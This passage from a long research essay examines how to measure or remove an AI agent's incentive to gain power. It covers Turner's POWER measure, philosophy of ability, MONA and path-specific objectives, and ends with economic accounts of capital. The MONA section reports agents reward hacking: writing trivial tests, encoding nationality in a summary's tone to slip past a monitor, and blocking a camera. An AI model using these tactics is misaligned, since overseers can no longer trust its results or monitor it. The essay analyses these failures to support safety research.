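- in the second, it can raise one outcome of its choice to a 1/2 chance, and the other three have a 1/6 chance each.

An agent that finds only one outcome bad does better in the first position, where it can rule out that outcome and be certain of a good one. In the second position, it would have a 5/6 chance of a good outcome. An agent that finds only one outcome good does better in the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. If we have no idea which outcomes an agent prefers, it could be of either kind. So no complete ranking of positions can predict which one an agent is more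 likely to choose for every distribution of goals consistent with that ignorance.

Some rankings hold whatever weights the goals are given. In the workshop, the second machine is better than waiting, whichever of the three goals the agent has. The refit, however, is better for clips and worse for hooks and springs, so whether it counts as a gain depends entirely on the weights. Absolute power ranks at the top under any weights, because an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain can do at least as well as any other agent by any standard. A measure of this kind is therefore most trustworthy for very large gains, which are the ones that worried Turner.

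### Gains that miss the measured goals

A list of goals can also leave out the one that matters. If the auxiliary goals covered only hooks and springs, the clip jig would incur no penalty. In 2018, Turner proved a result he called "no free attainable utility": an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other. But that other goal could be any goal a computer can represent, and it may be nearly identical to the agent's own, so a designer's list of thirty random goals may not include it.

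Turner saw that an improvement that worked only for the agent's own goal might escape the penalty. He hoped to catch such tricks with a separate check on the agent's intentions, which would penalise any step that brought its own goal no closer than doing nothing would. The check might catch a device with some odd mechanism for fooling the penalty, but an ordinary jig would pass because it does bring the goal of making clips closer. The check is also nearly the opposite of his 2020 equation, which penalised steps for making the agent's own goal easier to reach.

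The worst case for a limit on widening alone is an agent that covers the planet with machines that can make only clips. It would become less able to do almost anything else because the land and steel would be gone, and its POWER could fall too. To stop this agent, the penalty has to count narrowing as well, but then every clip made from steel that could have become something else would incur some penalty.

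## Measuring ability for agents that cannot find every plan

V* and POWER both assume an agent that finds the best plan for every goal. This assumption caused several of the problems so far. It means that a perfect planner counts as always having had the machines it went on to build, and that a patient agent with one machine has almost as much POWER as an agent with nine. Real agents miss most of their opportunities, so they can become more able just by noticing one they had missed.

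### Learning grammar and using it

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle described three people we might call knowers. The first has learned no grammar but belongs to a species that can learn it. The second has learned grammar and can use it whenever he likes, if nothing gets in the way. The third is using it now, on a particular letter A. Becoming a grammarian takes teaching, which changes a person, but using that knowledge either doesn't change him or changes him in a quite different sense. Aristotle thought it as absurd to say that using knowledge alters the knower as to say that building a house alters the builder.

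In *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, Bowin calls changes like learning "first transitions" and contrasts them with the step from knowing something to contemplating it. Aristotle noted that the two kinds of potential had no separate names, although a boy and a grown man may each become a general in a different sense.

By this test, an agent expands its ability when it changes itself, and otherwise only uses the ability it has. The test works well for learning, but it counts both fetching steel and building a machine as use, because neither changes the agent, just as buying a second saw doesn't make a builder more skilful.

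Modern philosophers also separate skill from opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two well-trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, and has the specific ability to serve. The other has no racquet and is miles from a court, so she has only the general ability. She knows how to serve but can't do it where she is.

In the steel workshop, an agent without steel has the general ability to make a clip, and fetching steel gives it the specific ability. Building machines also adds specific ability but not general ability, because the agent already knew how to run nine machines and just didn't have them. A ban on gains in specific ability would therefore stop the agent from fetching steel, while a ban on gains in general ability would not limit how many machines it builds. The encyclopedia also describes "narrow"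 abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, so exact copies share them wherever they are. A ban on gaining narrow abilities would not by itself stop an agent from taking over every factory on Earth.

### Being able to become able

A child who can't read can usually learn to. Some philosophers would say she has an iterated ability to read, meaning an ability to acquire the ability. In ordinary speech, an iterated ability isn't yet an ability, but in V* the two differ only by the delay from learning.

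Something similar happens in alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for stating what agents can bring about whatever everyone else does. An agent that always knows the full state of the world can eventually reach a goal if and only if it is already there or has a move that leaves it able to reach the goal eventually. Such an agent can become able to reach a goal exactly when it is already able to reach it.

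Bulling and Jamroga, in *Alternating Epistemic Mu-Calculus*, show that this rule fails when the agent's information is limited. In their example, a married man drinking in a pub knows that if he stops drinking and goes home, he will get back to his wife. But stopping will cause a memory lapse, after which he won't be able to rule out that she has left him because of his drinking. He knows a plan that will work now, but after its first step he will no longer know one. He is therefore able to get back to his wife, even though no next step leaves him able to do so.

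The example of the man in the pub doesn't settle whether Aristotle's pupil is already able to use grammar, because the man lacks information and memory, while the pupil lacks a skill. But it does show that the rule isn't part of what ability means, since the rule depends on what the agent can see and remember. In *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, Bulling and Jamroga (2013) conclude more generally that what agents can achieve is more sensitive to assumptions about what they can see and remember than researchers had realised.

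### A short-sighted workshop

The same workshop can be worth very different amounts to different agents, depending on how well they plan. Suppose it has one machine and gamma is 0.9, as before. Each morning the agent looks a fixed number of days ahead, finds the best plan for those days alone, and carries out only the first day of that plan.

| Days it looks ahead | Machines it ends up with | Value of what it does |
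|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 29.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 35.4 |
| 30 | 9 | 38.7 |

An agent that looks two days ahead never builds a machine, because making a clip on both days is worth 1.9, while building a machine today and making two clips tomorrow is worth 1.8. Over three days, making clips is worth 2.71 and building first is worth 3.42, so an agent that looks three days ahead builds one machine. It then has two machines and stops, because a third isn't worthwhile within three days.

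V* is 38.7 in every row because it measures the value of the best plan, whether or not the agent can find it. If the two-day agent learns to look three days ahead, its prospects rise from 10 to 18, although nothing in the workshop has changed. This is a gain even compared with the agent's own forecast, a comparison that showed no gain for a perfect planner.

But the conservation argument still applies as long as the agent's way of planning stays the same. If an agent correctly predicts its own behaviour, its expected total doesn't change as it acts, however bad its plans are. An agent that looks ten days ahead ends up with six machines, and if it knew this in advance, building them doesn't raise its expected total.

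### Suboptimal POWER

Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for limited agents. It relies on a function called pol, which takes a goal and returns the policy that the agent would follow for it. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. The new measure is

POWER_pol(s) = (1 − gamma) × average of V_pol(s')

For each goal, the agent takes one step from s using the policy that pol returns, and arrives at s'. V_pol(s') is the reward it can expect for that goal from s' onward under the same policy. If pol always returns the best policy, this measure is ordinary POWER.

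They motivate the change with the example of a lottery. One of the policies open to a player picks the winning ticket, but she can't know which one, so few people would say she is able to win. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made a similar point about picking cards from a pack, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He could pick a card that was either red or black on request, but he couldn't pick a red card when asked for red, or a black card when asked for black.

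Suppose the pack is face down and there are three equally likely goals: drawing a red card, drawing a black card, and drawing any card. Success gives a reward of 1. Each goal can be met by choosing the right card, so the best policies earn an average reward of 1. Kenny would succeed half the time when he wanted red, half the time when he wanted black, and always when he wanted any card, so his average is 2/3.

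In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent at a junction has 10^(10^10) possible actions. Half take it left, and these split evenly between two final states. The other half take it right. Of these, one leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The agent can experiment in a simulator, but it has practically no chance of finding either of the actions that lead to the third and fourth states.

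They consider three versions of pol. At first the agent knows nothing, so its policy is random whatever its goal. Later it knows how to reach every final state except the two hidden ones. In the last version it knows everything and always finds the best policy. If the reward in each final state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only its final state matters, the measure takes these values:

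| What the agent knows | At the junction | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything but the two special actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the junction, the partly informed agent gets the best of three random rewards, which averages 3/4, and the fully informed agent gets the best of five, which averages 5/6.

The agent can gain ability by improving pol, which moves it down the table, or by reaching a better position, which moves it along a row. It uses an ability by following the policy that pol returns. At the junction, this takes the partly informed agent left or right, and its average falls from 3/4 to 2/3 or 1/2 because it gives up the options on the other side.

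This is a clearer picture than V* or POWER gave, but which position is better now depends on pol. The partly informed agent has more power on the left and the fully informed agent has more on the right, so they would seek power by moving in opposite directions.

Extra options can even make a limited agent less able. Suppose that building a machine requires a working machine, and that a dealer visits for one day and offers a reward of 3 for the workshop's only one. An agent that looks two days ahead compares 3 with the 1.9 it would get from making clips, so it sells. It can then never build again, and it ends up with 3 instead of the 10 it would have got without the offer. A perfect planner would turn the dealer down and lose nothing.

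Agents that plan imperfectly may still seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the earlier theorems to a wide range of retargetable decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their goal or some other setting. He notes that useful ways of training AI often have this property, and shows that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

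### Opportunities a human-level mind could find

Turner explained the intuition behind pol in a five-minute talk published under the name TurnTrout. He imagined someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. This person probably has a lot of power as measured by average optimal value. Human brains aren't secure systems, so some strange series of twitches might incapacitate the soldiers as they watched. If so, the best policy for almost any goal would begin with those twitches. But no person could find such twitches even if they exist, so in the ordinary sense this person has almost no power.

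Turner's favourite solution was to ask how well a roughly human-level learning algorithm would do in a person's situation. The algorithm takes a goal and a history of observations and returns a policy. Its average success over many goals is the person's power. This definition makes precise his earlier suggestion to Shah that people think of power in terms of easily exploited opportunities.

Daniel Filan asked how this would apply to a system trained to play an Atari game, which might have a goal somewhere in its network but has no obvious place to insert a different one. Turner replied that for now the split between goal and algorithm was a conceptual tool, and that anyone who wanted to build the measure into a real system would have to worry about it. Philosophers have met a similar difficulty. One standard theory holds that a person is able to do whatever she would do if she tried. Keith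 Lehrer objected with a case, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a person with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. In both cases, we learn what would happen if the agent had a goal that it may be unable to have.

Rob Miles, another questioner, asked whether an agent locked in a box already has the power it will have outside if it has thought of a good plan for getting out. Turner called this "the big issue" and answered with the conservation argument, which says that the agent gains power only if its escape surprises it. Measuring an agent's ability with its own pol therefore detects lucky escapes and new ideas but misses planned escapes.

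We can avoid this problem by measuring the agent's position with another agent's policy. Suppose the workshop that can hold at most nine machines has a caretaker who does the ordinary job with whatever is there but never considers building a machine. With gamma set to 0.999, so that the agent is very patient, we can compare how much a second machine would add to the workshop's value for the caretaker and for a perfect planner. We can make the same comparison for a piece of steel in the steel workshop.

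| Who uses the workshop | Added by a second machine | Added by a piece of steel |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| The caretaker | 1,000 | 0.5 |

A second machine saves the perfect planner only a day, because it would have built one tomorrow anyway. The caretaker would never have built one, so the machine gives him an extra clip every day forever. A piece of steel saves either of them only a day's fetching. By the caretaker's pol, the machine is worth about 2,000 times as much as the steel. This gap is much wider than any earlier measure produced, and it grows as the agent becomes more patient. A designer could put a limit almost anywhere between those two values.

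The caretaker works as a benchmark because it knows how to do the job but not how to expand. Turner proposed a human-level mind, which would easily think of building another machine. By that standard the machine adds only 8.9, the same as for the perfect planner. The human-level benchmark would detect gains that an ordinary mind couldn't reliably make for itself, such as a great fortune or control of the planet. Turner was worried about those gains, so this benchmark may be the better choice for a safeguard, but it doesn't forbid expansion in general.

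Any benchmark less capable than the agent will also miss things that only the agent can use. If the agent builds a machine so strange that the caretaker can't work out how to run it, the caretaker's prospects don't improve, and they get worse if the agent takes apart his old machine for materials. A very capable agent could gain a lot of power in ways that a human-level mind would consider useless.

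Shah had doubted that appealing to intuitive power was any better than telling an agent to be nice. A benchmark algorithm partly answers this objection, because it doesn't have to refer to what people would perceive. But someone still has to specify which plans a human-level mind can find. Ben Pace told Turner that he didn't have a good sense of how to do this for people or for various AIs. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but admitted that he had no clean answer yet. A recent philosophical theory has the same gap. It holds, roughly, that someone is able to do a thing if some "practically available" action would achieve it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory doesn't reduce practical availability to anything simpler.

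A commenter on TurnTrout's talk proposed going back to the agent's own pol and using it in a penalty. The penalty for an action would increase with how well the agent expected to do afterwards at a wide variety of goals. Suppose the agent takes one step towards a button that would make it omnipotent. Having decided on that step, it would expect to take the others too, so the penalty would already be large. This would help with an agent that assembles a machine in a hundred small stages. But the commenter also saw a loophole. If the step towards the button is also a step towards the agent's ordinary task, the agent may expect the penalty to keep holding it back later, and the penalty for that step would then be small.

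### When learning is part of the policy

The distinction between improving pol and following it depends on what pol contains. Turner's learning algorithm takes the agent's history as an input. When the agent learns something, the history gets longer and the policy gets better, but the algorithm stays the same. So if pol is the whole algorithm, learning is just running pol, and Aristotle's pupil is exercising an ability when he studies grammar.

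The measured ability of the agent at the junction depends on how we describe the agent. It starts with random policies and then learns its way around in the simulator. If we describe it by the policies it knows so far, its ability rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If we include the learning in pol, and the agent does all of it in the simulator before taking a step, its ability is 3/4 from the beginning and learning adds nothing. We could also treat the agent's memory as part of the state, in which case learning moves it to a better state.

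Abel and colleagues faced a similar choice in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), when defining what it means for an agent never to stop learning. They start from a chosen set of base behaviours and describe the agent as searching among them. The agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one of these behaviours, so a continual learner is an agent that keeps switching forever. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on which set was chosen.

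In the steel workshop, the agent fetches steel one day and bends it the next. Suppose the base behaviours are "always fetch", "always bend" and "always wait". The agent never settles on any of them, so by this definition it goes on learning forever. If we add "fetch when there is no steel and bend when there is", the agent follows that behaviour from the first day, so it counts as never learning anything, even though its actions are the same as before.

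A designer could use this on purpose by choosing base behaviours that represent what the agent is already supposed to be able to do. For a paperclip workshop, these might include every sensible way of running one machine and keeping it supplied with steel. The agent would be using its abilities while it stayed within the set and expanding them if it moved outside. This gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the set, but choosing it amounts to listing permitted behaviour, much as the factory owner did when he told his manager not to upgrade the machines.

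### Thinking for longer

Thinking is hard to classify as using an ability or gaining more of it, even when the agent learns no new facts. A chess player who knows the rules already has all the information needed to work out the best move, but she'll usually find a better move if she thinks for another hour. She seems to be using her ability to play chess. In the workshop, though, looking ten days ahead instead of two raises the value of what the agent does from 10 to 35.4, which looks like a large gain in ability.

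Suppose the two-day agent can spend today thinking instead of making a clip, which will let it look ten days ahead from tomorrow on. Thinking is worth 0.9 × 35.4 = 31.9, and carrying on as before is worth 10. By Shah's argument, a day of thinking is the same kind of action as building a machine, because all of its value comes later. Its benefit also lasts, as a machine's does, since the agent will plan better on every later day.

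Now suppose that the day's thinking helps with only one decision. Tomorrow the agent looks ten days ahead and builds a second machine, then goes back to looking two days ahead. The thinking is used up, as a piece of steel would be, but the machine remains. The agent will make two clips a day from then on, which makes the day of thinking worth 16.2. So thinking that helps only temporarily can still lead to a permanent expansion.

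Turner's suggestion of limiting search time gives one way to separate running pol from improving it. If pol is a search that stops after an hour, thinking for up to an hour is running pol. An agent that gives itself a second hour, or buys a computer that is twice as fast, has improved pol. The designer has to choose the limit, and a longer one lets the agent find more of its opportunities for expansion, which then count as abilities it already had. With no limit and a perfect model of the world, pol returns the best policy for every goal, and the measure becomes ordinary POWER again.

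## Removing the incentive instead of measuring the gain

Every proposal so far has been an attempt to measure how much ability an agent gains. A designer can instead set up the reward so that the agent has no incentive to gain ability. One way is to have the agent plan only for immediate reward. Another is to have it plan for later reward too, but exclude reward that comes through certain named things, such as the number of machines in the workshop.

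### Agents that ignore the future

A myopic agent, whose gamma is 0, is useless, as Shah predicted. It never builds a machine, but it also never fetches steel or replaces a worn belt.

Giving the agent a slightly longer horizon works only while the two workshops are separate. An agent that plans two days ahead will fetch steel, since a clip tomorrow is worth 0.9 today, and it won't build a machine when materials are free.

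Suppose one workshop can build machines and also needs steel. Each trip brings back one crate of steel, enough for one day's work with any number of machines. The agent can hold one crate at a time and keep it indefinitely. Each day, the agent either fetches a crate, makes one clip per machine, builds a machine, or waits.

An agent that plans two days ahead starts by fetching a crate. It can then make one clip today and none tomorrow, or build a machine today and make two clips tomorrow, which is worth 1.8. So it builds the machine, and the same comparison leads it to keep building until it has nine. In this workshop, a two-day horizon is enough for an agent to expand as far as a perfect planner would, while an agent with a one-day horizon never starts.

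### Approval in place of planning

Shah later helped to design a myopic agent that isn't useless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Shah is the senior author. The agent optimises one step at a time, but its reward for each step has two parts:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

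The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer might be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or another AI. An overseer who knows how clips are made would approve of fetching steel, and the agent would fetch it to get the approval, without planning to make a clip.

In a blog post about the method, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah grant that an agent that doesn't plan might be "safe but overtly useless". They explain that ordinary reinforcement learning gets foresight from optimisation, by passing later rewards back to the actions that led to them, which can produce plans that nobody understands. MONA gets all its foresight from the overseer, so training gives the agent a reason to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

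MONA is aimed at reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. It deals with hacks that take several steps, where an early action leads to reward only because of what it sets up. Building a machine leads to reward in the same way, though it needn't be objectionable. The blog post adds that rewarding outcomes over long periods strengthens the incentive to pursue convergent instrumental goals.

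### Three experiments and a later test

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on the reward used in training, but higher on tests the researchers had held back.

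In another setting, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

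The MONA agent averaged about that. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and hardly ever set off the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, more negatively, and then to base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

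The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld in which an agent earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, earning the reward twice. The MONA agent, whose approval came from a model of the intended behaviour, pushed in one box and did not block the camera. When the researchers removed the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, which supports Shah's point about greedy agents.

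*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results, the ordinary agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Those results rely on a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. We can't infer much from either figure about the agent's behaviour after longer training.

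### Which preparation to approve

None of these experiments asked the overseer to tell a new machine from a crate of steel. Suppose the overseer of the combined workshop would never think of building a machine himself. To decide how much to approve of an action, he estimates how well he could carry on afterwards with his usual routine of fetching a crate one day and making clips the next. With k machines, this routine is worth 4.74k if he starts without steel and 5.26k if he starts with a crate. When there is one machine and no steel, he gives these approvals:

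| Action | Approval for usefulness | Approval if he refuses new machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a crate | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Build a machine | 8.53 | 0 |
| Wait | 4.26 | 4.26 |

The overseer wouldn't have thought of building a machine, but once the agent proposes it, he can see that two machines are better than one. If he approves whatever is useful, the agent keeps building until it has nine machines. This happens even though he uses the most cautious of the six kinds of approval that Farquhar and colleagues list, in which the overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself.

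Their theorems support this. An agent trained with this kind of approval does at least as well as the person whose routine it is based on. If the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the myopic agent behaves like an ordinary optimal planner, much as it did when V* was the shaping potential.

Myopia alone doesn't prevent expansion. The overseer has to refuse to approve a machine even when he sees that it would be useful, while still approving the steel. MONA lets him do this by judgement, one action at a time, without a formula. But he needs some idea of what counts as expansion, which the formulas were meant to supply.

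The agent does become less likely to expand its abilities in ways the overseer can't understand, because building a machine earns no approval if the overseer can't see the point of it. But the agent also misses good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, but suggest it for future ones whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

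The overseer also has to judge actions without checking how they turn out. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval for a summary came from having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and scoring the result, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. At the far end of the list of six, the overseer watches the whole task play out and passes the final reward back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the workshop, an overseer who waited to see how many clips each action led to would reward the agent for building machines, whether he meant to or not. In the discussion below the blog post, Shah allowed a small exception, saying he would let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, mainly to avoid silly mistakes.

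### When greed is unsafe

Evan Hubinger's caveat about Turner's equation was that ignoring immediate reward is safe only if greedily pursuing that reward is safe. This applies to myopic agents too, because a single step may be long enough to do a lot of damage. With month-long steps, for example, a fully greedy agent spent fourteen days building machines. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps too short for any one to have an unacceptably dangerous effect, but admit that nobody knows how short that would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

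The reward for a single step can also be wrong. In the programming experiment, an agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This hack needs no preparation, so MONA does not prevent it, although in that experiment a penalty for long programs removed the incentive to use it. An agent rewarded by an overseer also has an incentive to make its actions look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, which is plausible but depends on the overseer.

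Some training methods produce agents that plan ahead even though each update rewards only short-term results. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 agents that collect stamps and learn from updates every ten days. Every fifty days, a second process replaces the worst half with copies of the best half, which favours agents that give up stamps now to get more later.

An agent's reasoning can have a similar effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example in which an agent can either gain a reward of 1 or lose 1 so that the agent in the previous episode gets 10. An agent that expects its successor to reason as it does might choose the loss, since each agent nets 9 if they all do. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the reward for long-term schemes, but they don't guarantee that an agent will avoid them, because it may pursue other goals it picked up in training.

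### Protecting a variable

An earlier design lets the agent plan ahead but changes what it gets credit for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal diagram, where arrows run from the agent's action to the things it affects, and from those things to the reward. By their definition, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In the combined workshop, one chain passes through the steel and another through the number of machines. Cutting the chain through the machines removes the incentive to build them.

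To cut a chain, the designer picks a variable to protect and scores each action like this:

score = total reward if the agent takes the action but the protected variable follows its default course

The variable's default course can't depend on what the agent actually does. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to set it. The designer can work out what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge, use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or assume the variable stays as it is now.

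They had in mind things like a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what an agent should aim for and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the person's position is protected and the default is that it doesn't change, the agent expects the short way to stay blocked whatever it does, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to changes in the protected variable even though it gains nothing by causing them.

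### The workshop with its machine count protected

In the combined workshop, suppose the designer protects the number of machines, and the default is that it stays as it is. With one machine, the action values change as follows:

| Situation | Action | Ordinary value | Value with machine count protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steel | Fetch a crate | 18.4 | 4.74 |
| No steel | Build | 18.4 | 4.26 |
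| No steel | Wait | 16.5 | 4.26 |
| Crate in hand | Make clips | 17.5 | 5.26 |
| Crate in hand | Build | 20.4 | 4.74 |
| Crate in hand | Wait | 18.4 | 4.74 |

The ordinary planner builds eight machines, either before or after fetching its first crate. When the machine count is protected, building a machine is worth exactly as much as waiting, so the agent fetches steel one day and makes a clip the next. Fetching is still worthwhile because its value comes through the steel. This separates using an ability from gaining more of it more cleanly than any earlier proposal did, and there is no lambda to tune.

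Protection also works against some tricks that defeated earlier proposals. If the designer adds a shaping reward based on the number of machines, the agent still gains nothing by building, because the count in the shaping formula also follows its default course. The agent also gains nothing by getting a helper to build the machines, as in Armstrong's loophole, because it doesn't matter who adds them.

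The agent can still plan around changes it didn't cause. Suppose a supplier will deliver eight machines tomorrow morning, and the agent has one machine and a crate of steel. If the default course includes the delivery, the agent saves its steel for a day and makes nine clips with it. This plan is worth 42.6, while using the steel today would be worth 39.4. If the designer leaves the delivery out of the default, the agent uses the steel today.

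But protecting the whole machine count also removes the agent's reason to make repairs. Suppose the belt on the only machine in the workshop with free materials is about to snap. If the default is that the machine keeps running, making a last clip scores 1 + 9 = 10 and replacing the belt scores 9. If the default is that the machine breaks, the last clip scores 1 and the new belt scores 0. Either way, the agent makes the clip and loses the machine. The designer can fix this by protecting only the number of machines added to the original one. The last clip then scores 1 and the new belt scores 9, so the agent replaces the belt.

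This gives the factory owner's instruction a precise meaning. The manager should make as many clips as he can, but judge every plan as if it would add no machines. He can still stock up on steel, prevent breakdowns and plan a month ahead. But the owner threatened to fire the manager for adding capacity, while protection only removes the benefit of adding it.

### The price of protection

Protection carries no penalty, so it doesn't stop the agent from building machines as a by-product of pursuing something else. Suppose building a machine left enough scrap steel to fill a crate. Building would then be worth 4.74, the same as fetching steel, and the agent might keep adding machines for the scrap. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that protection makes an agent safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

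They found this problem in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who liked their recommendations came back more often. The researchers protected users' tastes but not their loyalty. Tastes still drifted, but less than with an ordinary recommender, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed tastes somewhat.

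The design also requires a lot of work from the designer, who has to draw the causal diagram, decide which variables to protect and give each one a default course. Experiments generally can't show how much reward the agent would have received if a protected variable had followed its default course, so she needs a simulator or extra assumptions. The diagram is obvious in the workshop, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt warn that in real settings it is often unclear how to divide the world into variables.

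The agent can still increase anything the designer leaves off her list. Suppose each day it spends tuning its machine adds one clip to the machine's daily output. If she protects only the number of machines, the agent tunes for eight days and then makes nine clips from every crate, as many as if it had built the machines. She could add the machine's speed to the list, but the agent might then find a way to run two shifts a day. She could instead protect the workshop's capacity as a whole, but she would have to define what capacity includes. Accountants already use rules to decide this when they list a firm's capital.

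## Capital and output in economic theory

Turner's factory owner assumed that a manager could raise a factory's output without changing its capacity. Economists separate income from capital in much the same way. If they can draw this distinction without referring to anyone's plans, a designer could use it too.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity at one moment, like the wheat in a granary at noon. A flow is a quantity over a period, like the wheat workers add to the granary in a week. In *The Nature of Capital and Income* (1906), the American economist Irving Fisher defined capital as a stock of wealth at an instant and income as the flow of services that wealth provides over a period. A house, for example, is capital, and the shelter or rent it provides is income.

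In the workshop, the machines are a stock and the clips made each day are a flow. Exercise then produces a flow, and expansion adds to a stock. But the steel on the bench is also a stock, so fetching more steel would count as expansion too.

Economists since Adam Smith had tried to distinguish capital from other wealth, and Irving Fisher collected their definitions to show how much they disagreed. Smith counted a fruit seller's stock, because it earns a profit, but not a house whose owner lives in it. Hermann counted the house, because it lasts, but his rule seemed to exclude the fruit. Kleinwächter counted only tools, while Jevons thought food was the most typical capital. Fisher suspected that no real dividing line existed. If capital means wealth for future use, even a plateful of food qualifies, because it will be eaten over the next few seconds. To show that any cutoff would be arbitrary,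 he asked whether capital should mean wealth whose use extends beyond seventeen days.

A businessman told Fisher that capital was everything a man had, including his automobile. When Fisher asked whether the cigar in his mouth was capital too, the businessman said no, then changed his mind.

Economists separate fixed capital, such as machinery, from working capital, such as coal and raw materials. In *What Is Meant by Maintaining Capital Intact*, Arthur Pigou compares both to the contents of a lake. Savings bring things into the lake, and everything eventually leaves. Yarn leaves when it becomes part of a garment, and a machine leaves when it wears out making other things. Using American figures, Pigou put movable equipment and working capital at about £9,000 million each. If equipment lasts ten years and materials last one, the country has to replace £900 million of equipment and £9,000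 million of materials each year.

This distinction is the closest match in economics to the difference between building a machine and fetching steel, but it is a matter of degree. A designer who forbade additions to fixed capital would still have to answer Fisher's question about the seventeen days.

### What an owner can consume

An owner who sells her machines and spends the money hasn't had a good year, however much she spent, and a measure of income should show her that. In *Value and Capital* (1939), the British economist John Hicks defined a person's income as the most he can consume in a week and still expect to be as well off at the end as at the beginning. This definition is close to the order Turner's factory owner gave his manager.

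The American economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons, who wrote about taxation in the 1920s and 1930s, defined income over a past period as what a person consumed plus the change in his net worth. Haig–Simons income therefore includes savings, and Haig described it as a gain in "economic power".

Fisher had already argued that counting savings as income counts the same thing twice. He imagined three brothers who each inherit $10,000 when interest is 5 percent. The first draws $500 a year forever. The second lets his money double over about fourteen years and then draws $1,000 a year. The third draws $2,000 a year and runs out of money in just under six years. A 10 percent tax on what they draw costs each of them $1,000 in present value. If changes in their capital also count as income, the tax costs the first brother $1,000, the second $1,714 and the third $158. The second brother pays tax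 on the growth of his capital and again on the later income that made the capital worth more.

Tax economists still disagree about whether to tax savings, but reinforcement learning follows Irving Fisher's accounting. The agent's reward is like the money an owner draws from a business, and V*, the optimal value function, is the capital value of all the agent's later rewards. If the agent were also rewarded for each day's rise in V*, the same rewards would be counted twice, once when V* rose and again when they arrived.

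Hicks then questioned his own definition because he couldn't say exactly what "as well off" meant. The simplest reading is that the money value of a person's property stays the same. Suppose someone has £10,010 and interest is 0.1 percent a week, but he expects it to be 0.2 percent from next week onward. If he spends £10 now, he will have £10,010 again next Monday. He can then spend nearly £20 every week, whereas the same sum a week earlier allowed him only £10 in the first week and nearly £20 a week after that. He is therefore better off by next Monday, even though the value of his capital is the same.

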